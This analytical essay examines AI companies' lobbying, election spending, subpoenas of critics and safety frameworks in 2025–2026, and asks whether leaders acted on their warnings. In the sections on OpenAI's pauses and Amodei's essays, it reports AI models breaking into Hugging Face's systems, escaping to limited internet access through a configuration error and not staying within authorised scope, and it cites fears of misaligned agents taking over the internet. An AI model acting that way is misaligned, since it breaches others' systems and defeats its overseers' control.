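Estimates of Alphabet's lobbying spending in 2025 differ. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a Bloomberg figure of $13.10 million, about $3.5 million less than Issue One's. Part of the gap may be due to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, which files its own reports and spent $2.22 million that year, according to Legilist.

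Lobbying filings on OpenAI's behalf up to mid-2024 did name bills. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four, including the CREATE AI Act, on access to research computing, and a bill on how federal agencies manage AI risks. Anthropic also lobbied on the CREATE AI Act in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress.

Anthropic spent less than half as much as OpenAI on lobbying in 2024 and slightly more than OpenAI in 2025. The gap widened in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By the end of June, Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025, though not all of this was about safety. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) listed defence procurement and AI in health care among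 the subjects of the lobbying, and in June Anthropic was also negotiating the release of its frozen models.

These sums are small by Washington standards, given that Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025. They are also much smaller than what people connected with the AI companies soon put into elections.

### Leading the Future and Greg Brockman

In August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million behind it. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. According to *Silicon Valley is pouring millions into pro-AI PACs to sway midterms* (Bellan, 2025), Leading the Future would use donations and digital ads to oppose candidates it expected to stifle the industry. The organisers copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's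 super PAC, which had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 rewarding allies and punishing critics in both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's spokesman.

*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes several parts of the network. Think Big supports Democrats, American Mission supports Republicans, and Build American AI, a nonprofit, runs issue ads and doesn't have to name its donors.

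The largest known donors were Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. The investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway gave smaller amounts. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, but it had its own reasons to want light rules, because it also has stakes in many other AI companies, including some that might find compliance harder than OpenAI would.

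Leading the Future's claims about its size need some care, because advertising a large sum is useful to the group if it aims to make legislators nervous. By April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the amount Leading the Future had raised at more than $75 million. The rest may have gone to affiliates or consisted of promises.

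OpenAI does not appear among the reported donors. Build American AI can keep its donors secret, so public records can't completely rule out a company contribution, but there is no evidence of one. Brockman gave his own money, though he is the company's second most prominent executive and his fortune is largely OpenAI stock. A legislator deciding whether to risk angering OpenAI would probably not have been very reassured that the money was personal.

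*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the couple's total political giving at $50 million over the election cycle, mainly to help Republicans. Much of what did not go to Leading the Future was a $25 million gift to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Altman personally gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Google gave the same amount. Hassabis's absence from the donor lists is not evidence of his politics, because American law bars foreign citizens from contributing unless they are permanent residents.

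### Anthropic's gift to the other side

In February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit co-founded by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, to support candidates who favour stronger AI rules. Anthropic later gave more. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That would put the company's share at about $40 million, roughly 13 times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

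Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the group's super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, so some OpenAI employees were funding opposition to candidates their company's president was spending money to elect. Anthropic also registered a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC. It takes contributions of up to $5,000 each from employees, according to Daily AI News' *AI Giant Anthropic Files to Launch 'AnthroPAC' Amid Clash With Trump Administration*.

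Public First's network closely resembles its opponent's. It has one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter of 2026. Like the opposing network's nonprofit, Public First Action can keep its donors secret, but the public knew about Anthropic's gift because Anthropic announced it.

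In that announcement, Anthropic argued that enormous sums were flowing to groups that opposed AI safeguards and that the other side had little organised money. Carson told CNBC that AI systems have benefits and dangers and that companies can't "just release them into the wild with no government concern". Vlasto told the same reporters that Congress urgently needed to settle on the right rules because companies and consumers were adopting the technology so quickly. His co-leader, Zac Moffatt, said in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* that the group backed candidates who understood "the need for a national regulatory framework".

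Moffatt's defence would be stronger if Leading the Future had worked mainly to get such a framework written. It did support Jay Obernolte, who helped draft the bipartisan federal bill of June 2026, but its biggest campaign was against the author of a state law that OpenAI had welcomed.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Think Big spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Instead of addressing AI, many of its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that serves the immigration authorities (and that Lonsdale co-founded). Super PACs including Public First's spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026).

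Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote without AI money. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He equated Leading the Future with OpenAI, which shows that Brockman's use of his own money did little to protect the company's reputation.

It is unclear whether the ads caused Bores to lose. His supporters outspent his opponents by more than two to one, and the attacks made him much better known. His loss may still have frightened other state legislators, who couldn't count on anyone spending $19 million to defend them.

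The super PAC Leading the Future also lost some of its support. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had planned to give another $25 million but backed out in September after protests from OpenAI's employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In October Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again. By then OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, and Brockman's donations to a group that campaigned for lighter ones had become awkward.

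### The November 2026 elections

Leading the Future won more often, but Public First won some of the races that mattered most to AI policy. NDTV Profit gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |
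| Notable winners | Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel, Valerie Foushee | Jared Moskowitz, Jimmy Panetta, Ben McAdams |
| Notable losers | Alex Bores (primary) | Darline Graham, Laurie Buckhout, Aaron Flint |

The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The Intercept found, according to HR NEWS, that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Primaries are cheaper to influence because fewer people vote and many voters don't know the candidates. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and she narrowly beat a challenger from the left.

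Leading the Future mostly lost the close races it spent money on in November. American Mission and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 supporting Buckhout in North Carolina and Flint in Montana. The Republicans backed by Public First did badly too. Democrats had a strong year, so none of these defeats can be read simply as voters' judgment on AI.

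Wiener's victory is the most important for frontier developers because he wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now sit in the Congress that decides whether to override state laws like these. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, won a competitive seat.

Both networks backed Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for him. Public First also ran ads for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. Donalds won, and he came out in favour of state AI rules. McAdams, one of the main beneficiaries of Leading the Future's money, called for federal "guardrails" after winning in Utah. Donors can't control how the candidates they help elect will vote, particularly when so many voters are worried about AI. In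 an election-day exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good.

Carson called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that a bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate. Hunt's point is more useful for predicting what Congress will do, because strict rules need the support of both houses and the president, and opponents need only enough senators to block a bill.

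### OpenAI's subpoenas

By then, OpenAI had also put legal pressure on its critics. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024 over its plan to move away from nonprofit control, and OpenAI countersued. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers used that case to send subpoenas, or legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. Several had opposed the restructuring, including Encode, which had also co-sponsored SB 53.

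Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, described his subpoena from OpenAI on X in October, less than two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought it to his home in August as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The bill was still before the legislature at the time. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, that he had refused to hand over the documents, and that he thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

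Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group called The Midas Project, similarly said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the restructuring. He wrote that if the company had only wanted to know whether Musk paid him, he would gladly have said no.

Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who had signed the letter against SB 1047, replied publicly that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding Encode, since the group had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. He said that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation and that deputies often deliver them. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only suggested ways to harmonise the bill with other rules.

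Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk. They were reasonable to ask Encode, and even more reasonable to ask the Future of Life Institute, which had also been subpoenaed and had accepted Musk's money years earlier. His explanation doesn't account for why OpenAI needed a lobbyist's messages to legislators about a safety bill that had nothing to do with its corporate structure. Lawyers tend to ask for more than they need, so the breadth of the requests doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. But answering a subpoena is expensive for an organisation with a handful of staff, and OpenAI's executives would have known that. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

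## Did the companies act on their warnings when it was costly?

A costly action is better evidence that a chief executive fears his technology than a warning in an interview is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an executive who truly fears his technology would call it dangerous in nine interviews out of ten, and one who only wants it to sound powerful would do so in eight. Hearing the warning then barely changes the odds that he is sincere. But if the first would postpone a profitable model half the time and the second only one time in twenty, a postponement multiplies those odds by ten.

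Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53, because it already did most of what the law required. Companies decide for themselves when to train a model, when to release it and how carefully to guard it, and these decisions can require far greater sacrifices. But even these decisions can be misleading evidence of whether a company acts on its warnings. An accident may have left the company with little choice, or it may have sacrificed less than it seems because caution also pleases customers, recruits and legislators. Outsiders also often can't check whether the company did what it announced.

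### The safety frameworks in 2025

By 2025 all three companies had a safety framework, a voluntary policy that ties precautions to what a model can do. Under such a policy, a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and commits in advance to the safeguards it will add if a model crosses a threshold (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Most of the burden comes only once a model crosses that threshold.

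When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied its "AI Safety Level 3" precautions for the first time. It could no longer rule out that the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model could. It therefore tightened its security against theft of the model and added filters that block help with such weapons. Filters use computing power and sometimes refuse harmless questions, and Anthropic accepted these drawbacks without an accident forcing it to act.

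The signal was modest, since Anthropic still released the model. Eight days before the release, it had also made its own security standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of its policy no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights. The change may have been justified, because trusted insiders are very hard to stop, but its timing makes the policy look less binding. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological weapons for its ChatGPT Agent in July, about two months after Anthropic, and Google reported in August that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for the same kind of danger.

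OpenAI had rewritten its framework in April. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause also removes the obligation when a less careful competitor is taking customers, which is when keeping it would cost OpenAI the most. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar exception in a footnote.

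In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and covered it under other policies instead, but by October Altman was publicly expressing concern about it.

The dispute over Google concerned a much less demanding commitment. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first short safety report about three weeks later, which led to the British lawmakers' complaint. Google explained the delay by calling the release "experimental", but it offered the model free to ordinary users within days, which makes the explanation less convincing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

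Writing a report on time shows little about a company's fears, because almost any company could do it. Failing to do so is more informative. Google's failure suggests that it prioritized the launch over a safety promise when it had the same few weeks for both, though it does not show that Google had skipped the tests.

### What independent graders found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for the nonprofit SaferAI. The 65 criteria were drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and were split into four groups that counted equally. A company scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 percent on one where it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring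 and two more reviewed it.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of 12 companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice of all 12 combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to matter when the scoring involves this much judgment. Google DeepMind's lower score is harder to dismiss. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four kinds of risk the graders looked for, including harmful manipulation, but it committed to less about who would make decisions and who would check them. The graders also found that its wording left more to the company's discretion.

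The benchmark was deliberately demanding, so 34 percent is not a failing mark in the ordinary sense. A fairer comparison is the 54 percent in the last row of the table, which a company would have scored by copying the best commitment any company had made on each criterion.

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all named loss of control among their main fears, but Stelling and colleagues called the industry's safeguards against it "vastly underdeveloped", because companies mostly described open research questions instead of precautions they would take. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the leaders' sincerity. Every company also scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.

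These grades are based on documents, so a careful company that writes little could score below a careless one that promises things it doesn't do. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers conduct, with 33 indicators in six areas. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, and no company scored above a D on planning for existential danger. The institute grades strictly, but its ranking of the three companies matches SaferAI's.

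### Anthropic's two decisions in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had graded. Since 2023, the company had pledged to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the world could become less safe. It offered published safety plans and regular risk reports in place of the earlier pledge.

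The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 and made the pledge instead. The pledge was valuable as a signal because it would be hardest to keep when competitors were close behind, and the new policy exempts that case. No accident or regulator forced the change. The change is the strongest piece of evidence that commercial competition made Anthropic less cautious, though OpenAI had added an exception to its own policy ten months earlier.

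In the same week, Anthropic refused a demand from the Defense Department, one of its largest potential customers, to allow the use of Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

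OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Altman said it contained the same two limits. But OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, so the limits depended heavily on how officials read existing law. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic. Google had removed its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier.

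The government forced Anthropic to choose, but the company was free to accept, which would have been far easier. Consumers rewarded Anthropic by downloading Claude in large numbers, though it could not have counted on that when it refused. The dispute shows that Amodei would give up government business to keep a stated limit. It is less clear evidence of whether he would act on his warnings about catastrophic risk, because domestic surveillance, in particular, threatens liberty more than survival.

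### The pauses at OpenAI

In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, an Anthropic co-founder wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. The worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then do the same faster. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

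The signatories' seniority makes the letter more than a staff protest, and both companies' leaders later adopted its language. But the signatories were asking for the ability to slow down, and signing didn't require anyone to do so. The companies gave up little through the letter, though signing took slightly more courage for a junior employee.

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release while it secured its research systems. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI later wrote that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold.

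Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the work caused "significant costs and delays" for the company. The new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it covered. OpenAI expected staff to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, noted that investors were already disappointed. OpenAI's quarterly revenue had grown 18 percent, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

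Liu also reported online commentators' concerns that nobody outside OpenAI could see whether the safeguards were finished, and that "paused for safety" might become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. That suspicion is hard to rule out. Here, though, the incident was public and OpenAI went on to release Astra in September, so there is no particular reason to think it paused to hide a failed model.

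The August pause was mostly forced. Even a company with no fear of catastrophe would have repaired its systems after such an incident, if only to avoid lawsuits and new laws. OpenAI's framework added some pressure too, since it required stronger safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level. But OpenAI did choose the scope of the pause, which went beyond the systems involved in the incident.

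OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This wider pause covered training of all its most capable models and lasted until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then barred live internet access during frontier training, a lasting restriction. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the safety of advanced AI, had found further weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

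OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the better evidence that it acted on its warnings. OpenAI found in internal tests that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and gave up a product that it could have sold. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The events of the summer surely made the decision easier, because another public failure would have been ruinous, but OpenAI still had more freedom to choose than in either pause.

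### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down. In 2025 he had doubted that companies could. He now thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents like those at OpenAI but more capable could take over much of the internet.

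He said he had not supported calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so extra time would have achieved little. Current models, he argued, could show researchers what goes wrong, and another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. This is a coherent reason for changing his mind, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because it puts the right time to slow down after the company had caught up with its competitors.

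In the essay, Anthropic committed itself to only one of Amodei's three steps, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The other two steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide, depended on others. If, as Amodei wrote, a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", asking for one was not very costly.

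Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a fair objection to the essay, since a leader can gain when everyone slows down together. It is a weaker objection to admitting evaluators, who can embarrass the company. Anthropic brought in METR in October, and in November METR published its finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

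Amodei was also under pressure from his own staff. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that two Anthropic researchers had recently left with public warnings. Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and Joe Benton said they were underinvesting in safety. No government or accident forced Amodei to write, but a chief executive who needs to keep such researchers has a practical reason to voice similar warnings.

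Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The next day he added that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. He went further than Amodei, who thought some forms of coordination would need government help. Altman also called a 2026 stock-market listing "ill-advised" because of safety concerns, as International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reported. This was a smaller sacrifice than it sounded, because his chief financial officer had told employees a month earlier that a listing could come "as early as 2027".

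The Indian Express listed Hassabis among those who agreed, without quoting him. In July he had proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown, so his agreement is unsurprising, and it didn't require Google to give anything up.

### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic slowed its own work eleven weeks after the essay. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers had to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building its next model, from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment were not good enough by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

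Amodei said no safety incident had caused Anthropic's delay in pre-training its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

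The company also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research could go ahead. The delay gives people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. Amodei wanted Congress to require a delay of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

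Of the companies' actions in 2026, the training delay comes closest to a voluntary slowdown. Anthropic lost time against competitors who, by Amodei's estimate, were rarely more than a few months behind or ahead, and the delay went beyond anything the February policy clearly required. However, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued and would recover part of the lost time. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market debut eleven days before the essay, so it could afford to wait, and its shares rose about 8 percent that morning.

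Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the company sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to. The events of 2026 support Mowshowitz. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, defied the Defense Department and then delayed a model, though it hadn't promised to.

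A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Like Altman's 2023 request for licences, the proposal would bind OpenAI later, because the company does not yet have such a system.

No comparable pause at Google is publicly known. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and therefore a weak source, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had suffered no public incident like OpenAI's, so nothing had forced it to stop. Hassabis may also think, as Anthropic argued in February, that slowing down alone achieves little. Google's releases made waiting more expensive for Anthropic and OpenAI, because customers had something newer to buy while they waited.

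## Why did leaders with similar fears lobby for different policies?

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis named much the same dangers in 2025, chiefly misuse by hostile people and loss of control over AI, but their companies disagreed about SB 53, chip exports and blocking state laws. Observers have offered five explanations. The companies may have had different business interests. Their leaders may sincerely disagree about whether unsafe AI or Chinese leadership in AI is the greater danger. The companies may have adapted to the government in power. The warnings may be a business tactic. Or the leaders who give interviews may have little say over the lobbying.

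Several of these explanations can be true at once, and any of them is easy to fit to events afterwards. A fairer test is to compare what someone would have expected from each explanation at the start of 2025 with what the companies then did.

### Commercial interest

A cynic would say that the companies lobbied for the rules that would cost them least or cost their competitors most, whatever their leaders feared. Google and OpenAI had foreign data centres or plans for them, and wanted looser chip rules for most countries, while Anthropic had no such business and wanted tighter rules. No other explanation fits any of the three disputes as well.

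Commercial interest explains less about state laws. The cheapest outcome for any developer was for Congress to block those laws and put nothing binding in their place, which is close to what OpenAI and Google requested in March 2025. Anthropic would have saved money too, but Amodei argued against it. Low compliance costs also don't explain why Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI didn't endorse it. A cynic can argue that Anthropic already did most of what the bill required, so the law would bind its competitors more than itself, but OpenAI could have complied almost as easily.

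Anthropic also turned away some customers. In an October 2025 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the company was the only frontier developer to restrict sales of its services to companies under Chinese control, and that this meant "forgoing significant short-term revenue". He gave no figure, so outsiders can't judge how much revenue Anthropic gave up.

### A sincere disagreement about China

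If the worst outcome is an authoritarian government getting superintelligence first, a rule that slowed American developers by six months could be dangerous even if it made every American model a little safer. Altman listed this outcome first when he was asked about his fears at the bankers' conference in July 2025. Someone who believed this was the worst outcome could oppose state safety laws because they feared catastrophe.

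Amodei seems to fear China at least as much as Altman does, which weakens this explanation. In his October statement he wrote that the real risk to American leadership was filling China's data centres with American chips that China couldn't make, not a single state law covering only the largest companies. The leader most worried about China should want the tightest chip controls, and Anthropic was the company asking for them.

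OpenAI's defenders could reply that the two companies had different strategies for beating China. Anthropic wanted to deny it computing power, whereas OpenAI wanted the rest of the world to rely on American technology. When Senator Andy Kim asked about this at the May 2025 hearing, Altman answered that he wanted other countries to use both American chips and ChatGPT, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's loose paraphrase in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Mowshowitz complained that the witnesses were treating a race for market share as though it were a race for AI itself. His complaint was reasonable, because selling more subscriptions in Malaysia doesn't stop China from building a dangerous system, although the revenue may help pay for the next American system.

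In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) examines the wider argument that safety rules help China. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's reference to a "global AI competition". His title adapts the Cold War phrase "mutually assured destruction" to describe countries that each drop their safeguards for fear that the others will, which leaves them all less safe.

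Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and asks whether deregulation would deliver it. That would require three things to be true:

- **A lead has to last.** Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
- **Rules have to slow developers down a great deal.** He cites a review of research on environmental regulation, which found that its effects on companies' competitiveness were generally small.
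- **Racing without safeguards has to make a country safer.** Abiri borrows the near, medium and long-term threats that Amodei described to the Senate in 2023. He argues that deregulation worsens cyberattacks and disinformation first, then spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and finally encourages countries to deploy AGI they can't control.

His point about short-lived leads is a strong argument against the House's moratorium, because an advantage that can almost vanish in a year is a poor reason to suspend state safety laws for ten years. It is a weaker argument against chip controls, because a Chinese developer might match an American model's performance and still have far fewer chips for serving customers or training a successor. But the shrinking gap is also a problem for Amodei, who hoped for a lead of a year or two and wanted developers to use part of it to work on safety.

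Some rules slow developers more than others. SB 53 required so little of the largest companies that it could hardly have ended America's lead in AI. A licence that took a year to obtain might end it, and research on factories and power stations can't be used to predict the effect of a year's delay in AI.

Abiri also writes that the argument persists despite its flaws because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories. That may be so, but Altman could be wrong about China and still mean what he says.

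### Adapting to the government in power

Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025) that he had believed Altman and probably shouldn't have. He called Altman "phenomenal at reading the room, and telling people what they want to hear". In 2023, senators regretted failing to regulate social media and didn't want to repeat that failure, and Altman asked them for a licensing agency. By 2025, many senators wanted to hear how America would win, and Altman told them that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Mowshowitz guessed, a little more kindly, that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes".

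If companies mainly follow the government, all three should have backed the Trump administration on preemption, stayed away from state bills and eased their positions on chip export controls when officials did. OpenAI and Google came close to this pattern. Anthropic adapted its tone much more than its policy requests. It opposed the moratorium, endorsed SB 53 and objected when the administration allowed H20 sales again.

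But some prominent Republicans also disagreed with the White House, which made it less dangerous for Anthropic to do so. Senator Rick Scott wanted states to remain free to innovate and Senator Ron Johnson thought a ten-year freeze "might be a little long", according to Bloomberg's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. On chips, Amodei could cite Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley.

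Adaptation also can't explain what OpenAI did before Trump returned. The company lobbied to lighten the European AI Act in 2022 and opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. It had resisted binding rules on its own products fairly consistently, even though Altman's language changed a lot between his two hearings.

The administration changed course in 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reported that a new frontier model had led officials to reconsider their view that people exaggerated AI's dangers. The government then restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a settled procedure. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) that companies now faced "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and couldn't plan. By September, Google and OpenAI were both asking for binding national rules.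 They may have been adapting to the administration's new position, but they may also have wanted predictable rules or been frightened by their own models. OpenAI asked for more than the White House wanted, so it doesn't seem to have been simply following the administration.

### Speakers and lobbyists

A company's lobbying may not follow from its most famous employee's fears. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but he answers to Pichai, and Google's policy staff write its letters. They also have to protect a search engine and a cloud business. Google and Hassabis could therefore both have been honest when Google complained about too much attention to AI's risks and Hassabis, a month later, called those risks significant.

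If leaders' limited control over their companies explains the gap between their warnings and the companies' lobbying, the gap should be widest where the leader has the least control. Google fits this pattern, but OpenAI doesn't, because Altman runs the company and argued against prior approval himself. Even for Google, limited control explains only why Hassabis's fears had little influence on the company's requests, not why the company made them. The obvious candidate is commercial interest. Hassabis had also asked only for international rules, so Google's opposition to state laws didn't contradict his position.

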